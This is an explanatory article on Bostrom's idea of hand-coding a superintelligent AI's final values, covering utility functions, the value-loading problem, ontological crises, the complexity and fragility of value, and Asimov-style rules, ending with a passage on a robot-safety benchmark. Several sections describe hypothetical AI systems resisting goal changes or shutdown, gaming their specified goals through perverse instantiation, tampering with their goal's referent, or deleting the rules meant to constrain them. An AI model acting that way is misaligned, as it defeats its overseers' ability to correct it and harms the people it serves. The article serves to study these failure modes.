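# Explicit Representation: Writing Final Values Directly into a Superintelligent AI

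## What it means to write a final value in code

Explicit representation is a proposed method for giving an artificial intelligence its goals, in which programmers work out everything they want the AI to pursue and write it in code. The name comes from *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a book about machines that would far surpass humans in almost every kind of thinking. Chapter 12 surveys ways of giving such a machine human values. It covers explicit representation first, in about two pages (185 to 187 in the 2014 hardback, roughly 226 to 228 in later editions). Bostrom concludes that the method might work for very simple or self-limiting goals but looks hopeless for human values in a machine that acts freely in the world.

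### Final goals and utility functions

An agent's final goal is what it pursues for its own sake. Anything else it pursues is instrumental, a means to that end. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, uses the stock example of an AI whose final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. This AI might mine ore, but only to get metal for paperclips. It would stop mining if it found a cheaper source of metal, but it would have no comparable reason to stop making paperclips.

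The usual formal way to state a final goal is a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome or, more generally, to each "possible world", a complete way that things might turn out. An agent that maximises expected utility considers each action open to it, multiplies the utility of every possible world by the probability of that world given the action, adds up the products, and takes the action with the highest total:

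EU(a) = Σ P(w | a) × U(w)

Here a is an action, w runs over the possible worlds, P is the agent's probability and U its utility function.

Suppose an AI runs a ward of 100 patients and has to choose between two drugs. It believes that the new drug has a 70 per cent chance of curing everyone and a 30 per cent chance of curing no one, and that the old drug will cure exactly 60. If its utility function counts cured patients, the new drug scores 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 = 70 and the old one scores 60, so the AI gives the new drug. If the programmers then subtract 50 from the utility of any outcome in which nobody recovers, the new drug's score falls to 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 50 = 55, and the AI gives the old drug even though its beliefs about the drugs haven't changed.

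The agent's values therefore come entirely from its utility function, not from its rule for choosing actions. Bostrom gives the extreme case of an agent that assigns zero utility to every possible world, which maximises expected utility whatever it does. No real machine could calculate the sum exactly, because there are too many possible worlds, so he treats exact maximisation as an ideal that an agent approximates more closely as it becomes more intelligent. Building a machine that approximates this ideal well is the general problem of AI. Chapter 12 deals with the problem that remains once that is solved, which is where U is to come from.

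### The value-loading problem

Bostrom calls this remaining task, getting a chosen value into an AI as its final goal, the value-loading problem. Part of the difficulty is timing. A primitive AI has no concept of a person or a person's welfare, so programmers cannot attach a goal to either concept. An advanced AI may have the concepts, but by then it also has a goal, and an agent generally has reason to keep the goal it has. If programmers ask the paperclip machine to adopt the goal of making staples instead, it can predict that the change would lead to fewer paperclips. Its current utility function ranks that future lower, so it has reason to resist.

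*Superintelligence 20*, a post from an online reading group on the book, suggests why programmers couldn't leave the AI switched off until it was intelligent enough to understand what they meant. The AI probably has to interact with the world for a while before it acquires the necessary concepts, and it acts on some goal while it runs. This argument assumes that an AI pursues goals while it learns. A system that learned human concepts from stored text without pursuing a goal would weaken the dilemma, which is one reason language models matter to the dispute.

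With explicit representation, programmers write the full definition of the AI's goal themselves, so they can give it the goal before it understands human values. It is unclear whether anyone could write such a definition.

### The argument against coding human values

The crudest way to store a goal would be a list that pairs every situation with the right action, or every possible world with its utility. A list is feasible for noughts and crosses, because nine squares with three possible contents each give at most 19,683 boards. But a black-and-white picture of 100 by 100 pixels has about 10³⁰¹⁰ possible states, and the world has far more. A goal therefore has to be a formula or rule that the agent can apply to situations nobody listed.

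Bostrom then imagines a programmer who has chosen happiness as the value to promote (he thinks justice, freedom or democracy would raise similar issues). The programmer needs a function that scores worlds in proportion to the happiness in them. It could add up the happiness of every person. Any programming language can do the addition, but none has a built-in term for happiness or for a person. A philosopher's definition is not enough, because the terms it uses, such as "enjoyment" or "fulfilment", also need defining. The definitions must ultimately be written in terms of "mathematical operators and addresses pointing to the contents of individual memory registers".

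Bostrom's last premise is that the chain would be very long, and that we fail to notice this because the complexity of our own goals is hidden from us. He compares this to eyesight. Finding the pepper jar in the kitchen feels effortless, yet the visual cortex has to reconstruct a three-dimensional scene from noisy, two-dimensional patterns of nerve firing, a task that occupies a sizeable part of the brain's surface.

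The comparison shows that an effortless judgement can rest on an elaborate mechanism, but whether human values are in fact complex needs a separate argument. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues from biology that organisms tell good from bad using many selectors that evolved at different times, work at different levels and respond to different contexts, and that most of this is implicit. The paper concludes that no single utility function could replace these selectors. Bostrom disputes only that a programmer could type such a function out, and some of the alternatives he favours presuppose that a suitable one exists.

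The computer scientist Ernest Davis, quoted in *Superintelligence 20*, thinks the comparison with vision weakens the argument it was meant to support. Computer vision is a central problem of AI, and anyone who imagines a superintelligence already assumes that researchers will solve it. A machine good at manipulating people would also need a good understanding of what people consider moral, and Davis does not see why it would then be so hard to get the machine to follow that morality.

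Davis is right about vision, but his optimism, if sound, applies to learning rather than hand-coding. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, points out that writing a formal criterion for recognising a cat in a video is difficult if not impossible, so programmers train a recogniser on examples instead. Somebody also has to build in the motivation to follow a morality the machine understands. Soares observes that people know what natural selection "intended" sex for, yet do not conclude that contraceptives are abhorrent.

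Bostrom writes that explicitly coding the complete goal "appears to be hopelessly out of reach" when the goal is to promote or protect some plausible human value and the builders intend the system to become a superintelligent "sovereign", an AI that acts freely in the world. Elsewhere he allows that coding might work for an extraordinarily simple goal, such as calculating the digits of pi, if the digits were all we wanted and we did not mind what else the AI did to get them. It might, for example, convert everything within reach into computers, a failure he calls infrastructure profusion. Coding might also work for domesticity, his term for goals that limit the scope of an AI's ambitions and activities.

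The summary table at the end of the chapter makes the same distinction. Explicit representation "may hold promise as a way of loading domesticity values" but "does not seem promising" for more complex ones. The alternatives in the table are evolutionary selection, reinforcement learning, value accretion, motivational scaffolding, value learning, emulation modulation and institution design. Motivational scaffolding, which gives a young AI a temporary goal and replaces it later, could still use hand-coding for the temporary goal.

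Bostrom qualifies "hopelessly" in an endnote, where he allows that advances in software engineering might just conceivably overcome the difficulty. A programmer can already count the faces in a webcam feed by combining libraries that specialists wrote, and future programmers will have richer libraries. *Superintelligence 14*, an earlier post from the same reading group, argues that the well-known botched specifications show what happens when a few people think for a short time, and that nobody knows how a thousand researchers would fare over a decade. Both points are reasons not to call the task impossible, but they are not reasons to expect success. The webcam example is also slightly odd, because a face library normally contains a trained recogniser, so a programmer who assembled "happiness" from parts like that would still be relying on learning.

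### Direct or indirect, coded or learned

Readers often confuse the classification of options in chapter 12 of the book with an earlier one in chapter 9, which includes direct specification and indirect normativity. In direct specification, people state the rules or values that the AI is to follow, as in "maximise the balance of pleasure over pain". In indirect normativity, they state a process that will determine the rules or values, as in "do whatever we would want you to do after long reflection". These two options differ in what people specify, while explicit representation and learning differ in how the specification gets into the machine, so either kind of goal can be written in explicitly or learned.

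| | Programmers write it in code | The AI learns it |
|---|---|---|
| **Direct** | A formula for pleasure and pain | A classifier trained on examples of pleasure and pain |
| **Indirect** | A formal definition of what people would want on reflection | A model, built from evidence about people, of what they would want on reflection |

*Superintelligence 14* describes direct specification as figuring out what we value and coding it into the AI, which fits only the top left-hand box. Bostrom is partly responsible for this narrow description, because in chapter 9 he lists the difficulty of writing computer-readable code as one of the obstacles to direct specification.

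The confusion matters because it suggests that an indirect goal escapes the coding problem. Bostrom's own example of value learning shows otherwise. Put a description of some values in a sealed envelope and give an AI the final goal of realising whatever values the letter describes. The AI does not know what the letter contains, so it weighs hypotheses and looks for evidence. In simplified form, it scores an action like this:

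EU(a) = Σ P(w | a) × Σ U(w) × P(V(U) | w)

The outer sum runs over possible worlds and the inner one over candidate utility functions. V(U) is the proposition that candidate U meets the "value criterion", which here means that U is what the letter describes. The AI can find out which candidate meets the criterion, but somebody has to supply V. The code must also specify the letter carefully. If it picks out a physical object without fixing a time, the AI may do best by overwriting the letter with an easier goal. If the code then defines time by the movements of a clock, the AI can change the specified time by moving the clock's hands.

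More ambitious criteria are even harder to write in code. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, proposed that an AI should carry out humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought further. In *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, Bostrom (2014) grants that this may be very difficult to implement, so he looks for less ideal substitutes.

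### Attaching a definition to the world

Even if a programmer reached the bottom of the chain and wrote a definition of happiness using only operators and memory addresses, it might not actually define happiness. Suppose a variable named HAPPINESS goes up whenever a camera registers a smile. If the programmer renamed it X17, the program would run exactly as before, because the variable's connection with the feeling existed only in the programmer's mind.

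The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named this the symbol grounding problem in 1990. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) describes it as the problem of how an AI's internal representations could be meaningful in themselves, regardless of how outsiders interpret them. Harnad's example was someone who knows no Chinese using a Chinese-Chinese dictionary, in which each entry leads only to more characters. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) adds that such a person could give flawless output without understanding any of it. According to *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022), Harnad held that some symbols must get their meaning from a relation to the world outside the system.

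He also thought the problem could be solved. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) describes his solution as starting with perception. The system forms sensory representations of objects and reduces them to categories. These categories ground a basic set of symbols, from which the system composes all its other symbols. This is awkward for explicit representation because programmers could write the upper part of a definition by hand, but it would rest on categories that the machine had formed for itself. The definition would hold only as long as those categories did not change.

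An agent's ontology is the set of objects and properties in its model of the world. People who write a utility function by hand must use an ontology they can understand. But de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, remarks that an agent with a fixed ontology is not very powerful. When the agent adopts a better model, its old utility function may no longer be well defined in that model. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

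In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) describe the difficulty as an open technical problem called ontology identification. The problem is how to find the things a goal refers to when the goal is written in one ontology and the world model uses another. They set aside the philosophy of value and use the example of making diamond, which has a simple definition in terms of atomic structure.

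In Soares's example, the programmers have an atomic model of physics. They measure diamond by counting the carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms, and they hard-code a tool that finds atoms in the AI's model of the world. Later the AI develops a nuclear physics whose basic objects are protons, neutrons and electrons. The tool finds no atoms in the new model, so every outcome the model describes scores zero for diamond, and the AI is indifferent between them.

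The AI still goes on acting. Suppose it gives the new physics a probability of 99.9 per cent and the old physics 0.1 per cent. If the old physics were true, running a diamond press would yield 10 units of diamond, and searching for places where primitive carbon atoms might exist would yield 50. Both actions score zero under the new physics, so the old theory determines all of the AI's choices, even though the AI almost completely disbelieves it. The press has an expected utility of 0.001 × 10 = 0.01 and the search 0.001 × 50 = 0.05, so the AI abandons the press and searches instead.

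A chemist would identify the nuclei with six protons as carbon atoms and carry on. A repair would have to enable the AI to make that sort of identification itself, for theories its programmers have never heard of. De Blanc tried to do this by looking for a map φ from the states of the new model to the states of the old one, so that the AI can score a new state by the old state or states it corresponds to. With a good map, translating a state from either model into the other, predicting the effect of an action there, and translating the result back should match the direct prediction as closely as possible. The two models should also predict the same sensory data. He measures the disagreement with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, and uses a search program to reduce it.

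His test case is an agent whose goal is to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. It believes the corridor has four squares, then discovers there are five. In the best of ten runs, the program matched the new right-hand end with the old one and split the new middle square about evenly between the two old interior squares. As one would hope, the agent still had a utility of 1 at the right-hand end and 0 everywhere else.

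The corridor is an easy case because the agent can see when it is at the right-hand end under either model. No comparable observation identifies carbon. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc, and it requires too much computation for large ontologies. He also rejects defining utility over the agent's sensory inputs, which would avoid the problem because the inputs remain defined whatever physics the agent adopts. Programmers care about what happens in the world, and inputs are a proxy that the agent may manipulate.

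Soares suspects that a real solution needs a better understanding of world models with several levels, since people seldom think about their surroundings atom by atom. It would also need a way to re-attach old labels when a better model replaces the old one, and in 2015 he thought formalising this would require new ideas. The programmers in his example label training data by counting carbon bonds, so learning a goal from examples does not by itself avoid an ontological crisis.

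### Whether learning a goal lets ethics in

Petersen accepts that programmers cannot code complex goals and draws a hopeful conclusion from this. He argues that even "maximise paperclips" is too complex, because the programmer would have to specify whether to count staples, paperclips 20 nanometres long, or ones so flimsy that they snap in use. Showing the machine a sample and asking for more things like it would still leave "like" to be defined. So if a superintelligence is to have a complex goal, it must learn that goal.

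But learning requires a standard of correctness, and whatever standard the AI used to correct its final goal would seem to be its real final goal. Petersen calls this Hume's dilemma. He proposes coherence as the standard, meaning the mutual fit of the agent's beliefs and aims, which he thinks is substantial enough to guide reasoning but too formal to count as a goal. A coherent agent's plans must fit with those of its future selves. If the agent is software that can copy and rewrite itself, no sharp line separates its future selves from its descendants, or its past selves from its designers. It will therefore take its designers' intentions into account, and then everyone else's goals, since no sharp line separates the designers from other people either. Ethical reasoning, he says, is plausibly just the process of making all those goals cohere.

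The obvious reply is that an agent can learn what others value without coming to value it. Bostrom says that his own value learner might know exactly what its makers meant and be indifferent to it. The learner also never changes its final goal, only its beliefs about what the goal requires, and the criterion its programmers gave it determines which beliefs count. Coherence will not fix a bad criterion. Petersen concedes a good deal here, citing the philosopher Allan Gibbard's suggestion that a Caligula who sought to maximise suffering could be thoroughly coherent. He puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent.

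Petersen also worries about goals that need no learning. Someone might specify a single prototype paperclip exactly, by alloy, shape and size, each to a fixed tolerance, and set a machine to make as many as it could. If that were enough to produce a genuine superintelligence, he writes, "we would still be in serious trouble". His argument offers no protection when the goal is simple enough to write out in code.

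## Why a nearly correct goal may produce a very bad outcome

Yudkowsky and others have argued that a final goal containing most human values could still lead to a very bad outcome, because a powerful machine may sacrifice whatever the goal leaves out. Final goals would then differ from many things that are useful even when incomplete, such as a map that is missing a few streets but will still get most drivers home.

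### A wish with something missing

Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) describes the Outcome Pump, an imaginary device containing a small time machine that resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs. The only history that remains is one in which the outcome occurred. Users can also express degrees of preference by assigning each outcome a reset probability. If heads triggers a reset 99 per cent of the time and tails 1 per cent, the odds are 99 to 1 that a fair coin ends up tails.

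The user in the story is in a wheelchair, and his elderly mother is inside a burning building. The pump does not understand English, but it has a scanner, so he identifies her with a photograph and sets the pump so that a reset becomes less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. The pump also has a Regret Button and steers away from futures in which the user presses it, but a burning beam kills him before he can reach the button.

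If he had ruled out futures in which the building's materials scatter too widely, his mother would have fallen from a second-storey window and broken her neck. A longer wish might also exclude futures in which the walls crumble, leaving no building for her to be inside, or in which rescue workers carry out her body after the fire. Each clause records his judgement of one path events could take, and he would need to judge every path. Asking for her survival would not be enough either, because he also cares whether she is burned or traumatised, and he would sacrifice the family dog to save her but would not sacrifice a stranger. Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality".

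The damage done by leaving something out of a wish depends partly on how strongly the device favours improbable outcomes. In the story, the explosion happened because the user rewarded every extra metre of his mother's distance from the building, which favoured histories that would otherwise have been very improbable. Suppose he had asked only that she be outside, alive and unhurt in ten minutes. The pump would then select from the histories that meet this condition, and the likeliest of them probably involve a fire crew. A firefighter might die in one of them, but ordinary rescues carry that risk too.

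In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to the essay, complaining that people misrepresented it as a claim that a superintelligence would struggle to understand or predict human values. He pointed out that the example does not involve an AI. He wrote that its subject is the complexity of human values, which matters because it determines how much information programmers have to get into an AI's goals. Whether this fits everything he and his colleagues wrote at the time is part of a later dispute with Matthew Barnett about language models.

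### Understanding what the programmers meant

Chapter 8 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* uses the term "perverse instantiation" for a way of achieving a goal as written that defeats what the programmers intended. An AI with the goal of making people smile might paralyse their facial muscles into permanent grins. If the programmers forbid direct interference with the muscles, the AI might stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. If they ask for happiness instead, it might implant electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres, or copy people's minds into a computer and replay a minute of bliss for ever.

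Bostrom accepts that a superintelligence might know that nobody wanted this. He argues that it would do it anyway, because its final goal is to make people happy as the code defines happiness, not to do what the programmers meant. It would use its knowledge of their intentions only to serve that goal, for example by working out how to avoid being switched off. His argument is sound if the AI's goal is a fixed piece of code that its growing knowledge cannot alter, which is how explicit representation is supposed to work.

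The smile example comes from an older argument. In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed that machines learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, and that designers then build this recognition into the machines as their values. Yudkowsky objected that a superintelligence rewarded for smiles might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard answered that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser that was more accurate than a human and would not mistake tiny pictures for happy people.

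Yudkowsky's *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011) returns to Hibbard's proposal as an example of a simple design that supposedly suffices. Photographs of smiling people are consistent with many different rules, so a recogniser can classify every photographed face correctly and still give its highest score to something that has never been photographed, which a powerful machine could then build. Hibbard's machine learns its goal, so this is not strictly an objection to hand-coding, and Yudkowsky himself recommends that AI learn human values in much more detail.

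Some writers have looked for a goal with no perverse instantiation. Prinzing, in *Friendly superintelligent AI*, proposes telling the AI to love humanity, meaning the caring and respect found between friends. He cites psychological research in which people would not call a relationship love unless one person was invested in the other's well-being for the other's own sake. He assumes that somebody has already worked out how to put such concepts into code. Even then, a religious zealot might sincerely believe that forced conversion is good for people, and Prinzing relies on a superintelligence to have better views about well-being than that. His instruction is short only because it leaves out everything the AI would have to know about what is good for us.

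### How long the full description would be

The Kolmogorov complexity of something is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A short program can print a million digits of pi, so the digits have low complexity. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than the complete list. (A change of programming language alters these lengths by at most a fixed amount.)

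MIRI's *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013), from the research institute where Yudkowsky works, holds that human preferences have high Kolmogorov complexity even after people have corrected them through careful reflection. Arbital's *Complexity of value*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, adds that this thesis covers only goals that are complete when the programmers finish writing them. The thesis does not rule out a short program that tells an AI to learn from people.

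The main evidence is the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many people and cultures value for their own sake, including life, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, fair distribution, achievement, adventure and a good reputation. Arbital argues that treating some items as means to others, such as freedom as a means to happiness, shortens the list only for an agent with limited options. An AI that can make small changes to society might promote freedom to increase happiness, but an AI that can do anything would skip freedom and manufacture brains set to maximum happiness. If that outcome seems to lack something, we must value freedom separately from happiness.

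There is also a counting argument against a simple description of human values. There are so many fewer short programs than long strings that fewer than one 1,000-byte string in 10²⁴ has a description of 990 bytes or less. If a full account of value is 1,000 bytes long, it would be surprising to find a short summary of it. But this argument applies to strings chosen at random, and human values did not arise that way. The recorded positions of the planets would also look incompressible to someone who did not know the law of gravity. Arbital accepts that no general proof rules out every simple proposal.

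Kolmogorov complexity also ignores running time. A very short program might identify human values by simulating billions of evolutionary histories until it found a species like us. Arbital excludes such programs because they would need far too much computing power, and because the simulated creatures might suffer and die. So the thesis is about descriptions that are short enough to write and practical to run.

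The philosopher Toby Ord raised a deeper objection in a comment on Wei Dai's *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome* (2010). The belief that value is complex fits well with moral anti-realism, the view that there are no moral facts independent of what people think. If values come from human brains, they can be complex because brains are. Moral realists have more reason to expect moral facts to be simple, just as physicists expect simple laws. Ord noted that 56.3 per cent of philosophers in a large survey accepted or leaned towards realism and 27.7 per cent towards anti-realism, and he thought Yudkowsky's readers were unjustifiably confident in anti-realism. Another commenter found that realism had a much smaller lead among specialists in the foundations of ethics, 42.5 per cent to 38.2.

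Ord is right that the thesis depends on unsettled philosophy. But his figures are weaker evidence for simplicity than for realism, since a realist can believe that everything on Frankena's list is objectively good. A simple moral truth might still be hard to code, because even "pleasure" would need Bostrom's long chain of definitions. Programmers would also have to be sure they had picked the right truth.

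### Why complexity does not imply fragility

Fragility of value is the claim that a small mistake in specifying values would be disastrous. This doesn't follow from the complexity of value, because complex things can tolerate small errors. A digital photograph takes millions of bytes to describe, yet it looks much the same after somebody changes one pixel in twenty. MIRI compares values to a ten-digit telephone number, where dialling nine of Yudkowsky's digits correctly will not reach somebody who is 90 per cent similar to him.

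Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009) argues that a nearly correct goal could produce a very bad outcome, using examples of minds that each lack one human value. A mind with nearly all human values, but without our dislike of repetition, might find the best possible experience and replay it until the end of time. A mind that valued our feelings, but not what they are about, might enjoy the sense of making a discovery or helping a friend without doing either. A third might make real discoveries with no conscious experience at all, though Yudkowsky is unsure that this is possible. He does not think every omission would be fatal. *In Praise of Boredom* lists sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three whose loss would do the most damage.

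The boredom example may remove more than boredom. A mind that still wanted knowledge would learn little from repeating a single experience, and a mind that wanted lasting friendships would need something to happen in them. The example leads to endless repetition only if a single perfect moment can satisfy all the mind's other values too.

*Formalizing the fragility of values* points out that small changes to a goal usually have small effects. If people are happiest at 20 degrees and their discomfort grows with the square of the error, a thermostat set to 20.1 causes a discomfort of only 0.01. But the paper also gives an example of a tiny change with the worst possible effect. Putting a minus sign in front of the whole utility function makes the machine seek the worst outcome instead of the best. A useful theory of fragility has to distinguish small mistakes that do little harm, like the thermostat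 error, from those that are disastrous, like the minus sign.

### Leaving out one attribute

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models a machine whose goal mentions only some of the attributes of the world that people care about. All of these attributes compete for limited resources. The paper gives conditions under which the machine makes people worse off without limit as it continues to optimise its incomplete goal.

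Suppose people's true utility is ln a + ln b + ln c, where a, b and c are amounts of three goods and ln is the natural logarithm. The amounts can total at most 30, and each must be at least 0.001. The programmers forget c, so the AI maximises ln a + ln b.

| | a | b | c | AI's score | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Best outcome for people | 10 | 10 | 10 | 4.6 | 6.9 |
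| AI ignores c but cannot reduce it | 14.5 | 14.5 | 1 | 5.35 | 5.35 |
| AI ignores c | 15 | 15 | 0.001 | 5.42 | −1.5 |

If something prevents the AI from reducing c, people do quite well despite the mistake. Without that protection, the AI takes the last unit of c to improve its score by 0.07, and people lose 6.8. The AI does this even though it doesn't dislike c, because c has no weight in its goal and even a tiny gain elsewhere raises its score.

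The result depends heavily on the logarithm, which falls without limit as c approaches zero. With square roots instead, the best outcome scores 9.5 and the AI that ignores c scores 7.8, which is 82 per cent of the maximum and well above the starting score of 3. Even with logarithms, people end up no worse off than they started if c cannot fall below about 0.0045. The collapse also happens only if c competes with a and b for resources and nobody stops the AI from pursuing the last 0.07. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find that people can do better if they can revise the machine's goal as it works.

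In the model, then, how fragile value is depends on what human values are like, and Dai suggests an answer that would make hand-coding easier. He imagines an alien with ordinary human values plus an overwhelming wish to fill the universe with matter that feels pleasure. The alien behaves much like us until it gets a superintelligence, which then produces a very simple future from its complicated values. Most human values may likewise stop mattering at large scales, because a modest amount of resources satisfies them. If only a few still matter at those scales, programmers might get nearly everything we want by writing in just those few.

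Suppose an AI has a million units of resources. Friendship is worth ten points a unit for the first 100 units and nothing after that, while pleasure is worth one point a unit without limit. The best division scores 1,000,900, and an AI that ignores friendship still scores 1,000,000. Dai adds that this argument holds only if values add together. If friendship multiplied the worth of everything else, leaving it out would reduce the total to zero. Addition alone isn't enough, since the logarithms in the table also add up. The loss from neglecting a value must also be small compared with the total. Many people would deny that a world without friendship is 99.9 per cent as good as it could be, and Dai says he does not know which of our values keep growing as resources increase.

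Katja Grace, in *But exactly how complex and fragile?* (2019), doubts that programmers would make such crude omissions. The standard examples come from a writer who spends an hour imagining what careless people might forget. A hundred people working for a hundred years might describe human values fairly accurately, and machine learning might get closer still. She notes that a hand-written description of a face would produce poor pictures, but modern systems learn from examples to generate convincing ones.

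Grace's comparison is good evidence that machines can learn complicated concepts. It is less clear that a learned concept would remain accurate when a system searches for whatever scores highest on it. A program that generates faces normally produces typical ones, much as the Outcome Pump would probably have produced a typical rescue if its user had asked for one. A maximiser would look for the highest-scoring image instead, and the image that a face recogniser rates most highly need not look like anybody. Grace also argues that a flawed AI would be much less dangerous if it gained influence gradually. People could then correct it or build others, and the outcome would depend on whether they corrected it faster than it gained influence.

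### How small the target is

Even a goal with no obvious omission might miss most of the value the future could contain. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, of the research organisation Forethought, argue for this in an essay in MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025). They give human extinction a value of 0 and the best future we could realistically achieve a value of 1. A future is worth 0.3 if it is as good as a gamble with a 30 per cent chance of that best future and a 70 per cent chance of extinction. They count anything above 0.5 as "mostly great".

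A pleasant, liberal future might still fall far short of what is possible. Suppose a hundred billion people live happy and free lives, war has ended and animals hardly suffer. This society might still treat conscious software as property, or be wrong about what makes a life go well. If only pleasant experience matters, rich lives full of effort and friendship use resources that could have supported far more bliss. But a universe of blissful machines would waste nearly all of its potential if achievement and friendship matter in themselves. People living in either world might never notice the mistake.

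Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that value may be a product of several factors, so that one low factor makes the whole product low. The numbers 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 average 0.78, but their product is 0.021. If there are five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average product is about 0.03, and only about one product in a thousand reaches 0.48. The utility function in the table has the same structure, because ln a + ln b + ln c is the logarithm of a × b × c. The product is 1,000 at the best outcome and about 0.22 when the AI ignores c.

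The five factors are an illustration, and nobody has measured how many there are or how they combine. The essay therefore also considers a range of moral theories. If value grows in proportion to resources, a perfect civilisation confined to the Milky Way achieves about one part in 20 billion of what is possible, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. Theories that cap value can be just as demanding if they count good and bad things separately, because a tiny proportion of bad things in a vast civilisation may then be enough to spoil it. A theory that subtracts the bad from the good before applying the cap is easier to satisfy, but it has the odd consequence that a minute change in the balance can move a future from worthless to nearly perfect.

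Yudkowsky predicts that a future without properly inherited human values would contain almost nothing worthwhile, whereas Moorhouse and MacAskill allow that a future far below the best could be wonderful in absolute terms. Their argument should worry programmers who want the best possible future much more than those who would settle for a good one.

A small target can be hit if people aim for it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) observes that very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, yet aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them. But those engineers could learn from crashes, while programmers who wrote a final goal into a superintelligence that resisted any change to it would have to get the goal right the first time.

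## Specifying something simpler: rules of conduct and modest goals

Programmers who cannot write out everything people value might instead give a machine something shorter, either rules of conduct or a goal so modest that pursuing it would leave most of the world alone. Bostrom discusses both in chapter 9 of *Superintelligence* and thinks a modest goal would be easier to specify.

### Asimov's laws as code

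The best-known rules for machines are the Three Laws of Robotics, from a short story that Isaac Asimov published in 1942. The First Law forbids a robot to injure people or to let them come to harm by failing to act. The Second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First, and the Third requires it to protect its own existence unless that conflicts with the other two. The laws fail even in that story, when a robot sent to fetch fuel on Mercury senses danger at the fuel pool and runs in circles, caught between its orders and its own safety. It stops only when a man walks into danger and the First Law overrides the other two.

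On page 139 of the 2014 hardback, Bostrom asks what the First Law would mean if someone made it precise. It might mean that the robot should minimise the probability that any human comes to harm. In that case the other laws never apply. If you ask the robot for tea, it could instead inspect the wiring and reduce somebody's risk of electrocution by one in a billion. The First Law outranks your order however small the reduction, so the robot inspects the wiring, moves on to the next hazard and never makes the tea.

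A programmer could drop the clause about inaction and forbid only actions that carry more than a one-in-a-million risk of injuring somebody. The robot could then make tea, but it could also take a million separate actions that each carry exactly that risk, and together these would have about a 63 per cent chance of injuring at least one person. The programmer would need one rule for adding up risks and another for comparing a large risk to a few people with a small risk to many.

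None of this settles what counts as harm. Bostrom asks how to weigh physical pain against social injustice or ugly architecture, and whether we harm a sadist by stopping him from tormenting his victim. He also asks why the law ignores animals and conscious software. Danaher (2014), in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)*, adds that people come to harm all the time, so a superintelligent robot might decide the safest course is to put everyone in an artificial coma. Defining harm to include comas would rule out only that outcome.

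Where the programmers put the rules also matters. Muehlhauser and Helm argue in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012) that a superintelligent machine will treat rules outside its goals as obstacles. It might delete the code that contains them or build another machine without them. If the rules are part of its goals, it has no reason to remove them, but the programmers then need exact definitions of "harm" and "human".

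Human laws are full of vague words too, and they work tolerably well. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that bans vehicles from a park, and his critic Lon Fuller asked whether it would stop people from mounting an army truck there as a war memorial. A judge can answer by considering the rule's purpose. Bostrom thinks a legal system may be the closest existing equivalent of a rule book for a superintelligence. But legal systems developed through long trial and error, legislatures can revise them, and judges and juries use common sense to dismiss readings that the lawmakers obviously did not intend. For an AI's rules to be interpreted this way, programmers would have to put a judge's common sense into code.

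### Why machine ethicists preferred hybrids

Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen reached a similar view of rules in *Moral Machines* (2009), although they were writing about robots and programs of limited ability, not superintelligence. They call an approach "top-down" if designers start from an ethical theory, such as utilitarianism or Asimov's laws, and try to turn it into a procedure a computer can follow.

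Rules can conflict with each other, and a single rule can conflict with itself. Muehlhauser and Helm, citing the book, give the example of a machine that must never harm people but is in a situation where every available action, including doing nothing, will harm somebody. A theory based on consequences avoids this because it ranks all actions on one scale. But the machine then has to describe its situation, generate possible actions, predict the results of each and evaluate them. Every result has further results, and if all of them are relevant, the theory gives no point at which to stop calculating. A person decides which rules and consequences matter in a particular case by using judgement that the theory does not supply.

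Wallach and Allen therefore prefer hybrids, in which designers set some principles and the machine learns the rest from experience. This seems sensible for a robot in a care home, where staff can notice a mistake and correct it. Muehlhauser and Helm doubt that learning from cases would be safe for a superintelligence, for much the same reasons Yudkowsky gave against Hibbard's smile recogniser.

### Rules that a trained model interprets

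In 2009 roboticists said they could not build Asimov's laws into robots because the laws were "in English – how the heck do you program that?" Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) quote this remark in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* and point out that it no longer holds. A designer can now put the rules, in English, at the start of a language model's prompt, and the model will apply them.

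The Google DeepMind researchers built a set of tests called ASIMOV to measure how well this works. For some questions, a model suggested a hazardous change to an ordinary photograph of a home or office, such as adding a small child next to the robot. An image generator made the change, and the model then wrote safe and unsafe instructions for the new scene. Other questions were based on injury reports from about 100 American hospitals, or on ethical dilemmas, some of them drawn from science fiction. The evaluation set has 2,273 instructions and 1,140 human labels.

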